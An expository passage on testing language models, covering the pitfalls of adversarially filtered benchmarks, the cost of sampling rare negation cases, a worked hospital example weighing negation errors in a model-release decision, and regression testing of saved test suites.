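Suppose model A fails on 100 of 1,000 items, and a benchmark keeps only those 100. Model A scores 0% on the benchmark. Model B also fails on 100 of the original 1,000, but its errors are unrelated to A's, so it gets about 90 of the remaining items right and scores 90%. The two models are equally accurate on the original set. Filtering also removes any kind of item that A always gets right. If A never fails on "not", the benchmark won't contain items with "not" and won't detect a later model's errors on them.

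Bowman and Dahl object less strongly to tests written by experts. Experts tend to write about the phenomena they study, so their items are a poor basis for a benchmark meant to cover a whole task. Bowman and Dahl accept such items for diagnosing specific failures and cite Naik and colleagues' stress tests as an example. They also recommend adding expert-written tests for social bias alongside the main score.

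The case for testing rare inputs comes from software engineering. Software testers deliberately run programs under unusual conditions, and Greer wants machine learning to adopt this practice. Finding rare inputs by random sampling is expensive. If one input in a hundred depends on a negation, a tester has to label about 20,000 random inputs to collect 200 that do. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a very large benchmark, with 500,000 examples and ten labels for each, would cost over $1 million.

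The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A negation test is a poor measure of general language ability, and its average with a typo test shouldn't be called "robustness". But a hospital that needs to know how often a model misreads "not allergic" can learn that far more easily from a negation test than from a general benchmark. Bowman and Dahl's objection applies fully when testers select items because a particular model failed on them and then use the results to rank other models.

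### A release decision

How much a weakness matters depends on how often it arises and what each error costs. Suppose a hospital uses a model to record allergies from 10,000 notes a month, and 100 of the notes turn on a negation. An ordinary error costs 1 unit of staff time to correct. A negation error costs 50, because it can lead to the wrong treatment. The hospital is considering replacing its model:

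| | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on the 9,900 other notes | 4% | 3% |
| Failure rate on the 100 negation notes | 5% | 30% |
| Total errors | 396 + 5 = 401 | 297 + 30 = 327 |
| Overall accuracy | 96.0% | 96.7% |
| Cost if every error costs 1 | 401 | 327 |
| Cost if a negation error costs 50 | 396 + 250 = 646 | 297 + 1,500 = 1,797 |

The new model is more accurate and would cost nearly three times as much. It avoids 99 ordinary errors but adds 25 negation errors, so it is worth using only if a negation error costs less than 99 / 25, or about 4 times as much as an ordinary one. This limit changes with the share of notes that depend on a negation:

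| Share of notes that turn on a negation | New model is cheaper if a negation error costs less than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 ordinary errors |
| 1% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 40 |
| 0.01% | 400 |

At a cost of 50, the hospital should therefore keep the current model unless fewer than about 8 notes in 10,000 depend on a negation. This calculation includes both Bowman and Dahl's concern about frequency and the defenders' concern about cost.

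The failure rates are the least certain part of the calculation. If the 5% comes from 10 failures on 200 independent items, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 2.7% to 9.0%, and the hospital should repeat the calculation with both ends of that range. Purpose-built sentences may also be easier or harder than real notes, so the hospital should check the rates on a sample of real notes that contain negations. Missing an allergy and recording one that doesn't exist may have very different consequences, so the two errors should have separate rows.

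The hospital could also use the new model and have a person read the risky notes. If a search for allergy words near a negation cue finds all 100, and reading each costs 2 units, the total is 297 + 200 = 497, less than for either model alone. This assumes that the person makes no mistakes and that the search returns few other notes. Reading 5,000 notes would cost far more than it saves.

### Keeping the tests for later versions

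Developers can rerun a test that a model has passed to check whether a later version has lost the ability. Programmers call this regression testing. Yang and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer of a model that detects abusive posts. The developer keeps a collection of capability tests, runs them on each update, and regularly reviews new posts to see whether the model needs further capabilities or depends more on existing ones. The scenario follows ordinary programming practice, but it is not evidence that the practice prevents failures.

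The tester should save the items and labels together with the prompt, settings, pass threshold and each model's answers. The answers are needed because two versions of a model can have the same failure rate but fail on different items. Suppose the old and new versions each fail on 10 of 200 items, but 7 of the new version's failures are sentences with "no longer" that the old version got right. The failure rate would not show this loss, which customers may notice.

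A service that uses a company's hosted model also needs to repeat the tests on a schedule. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* notes that providers may change the model behind the same address. Running the tests only when the provider announces a new version could miss such a change.

The collection also needs maintenance. The team can turn errors from real use into new items once someone has checked their labels, and should stop counting items towards a pass once they have become public or entered the training data. The team should also keep part of the collection out of everyday development, so that the final check before a release uses items it hasn't been tuning to. Items that every version passes no longer help to choose between models, but they take little effort to run and can still catch a later version that starts ignoring "not".
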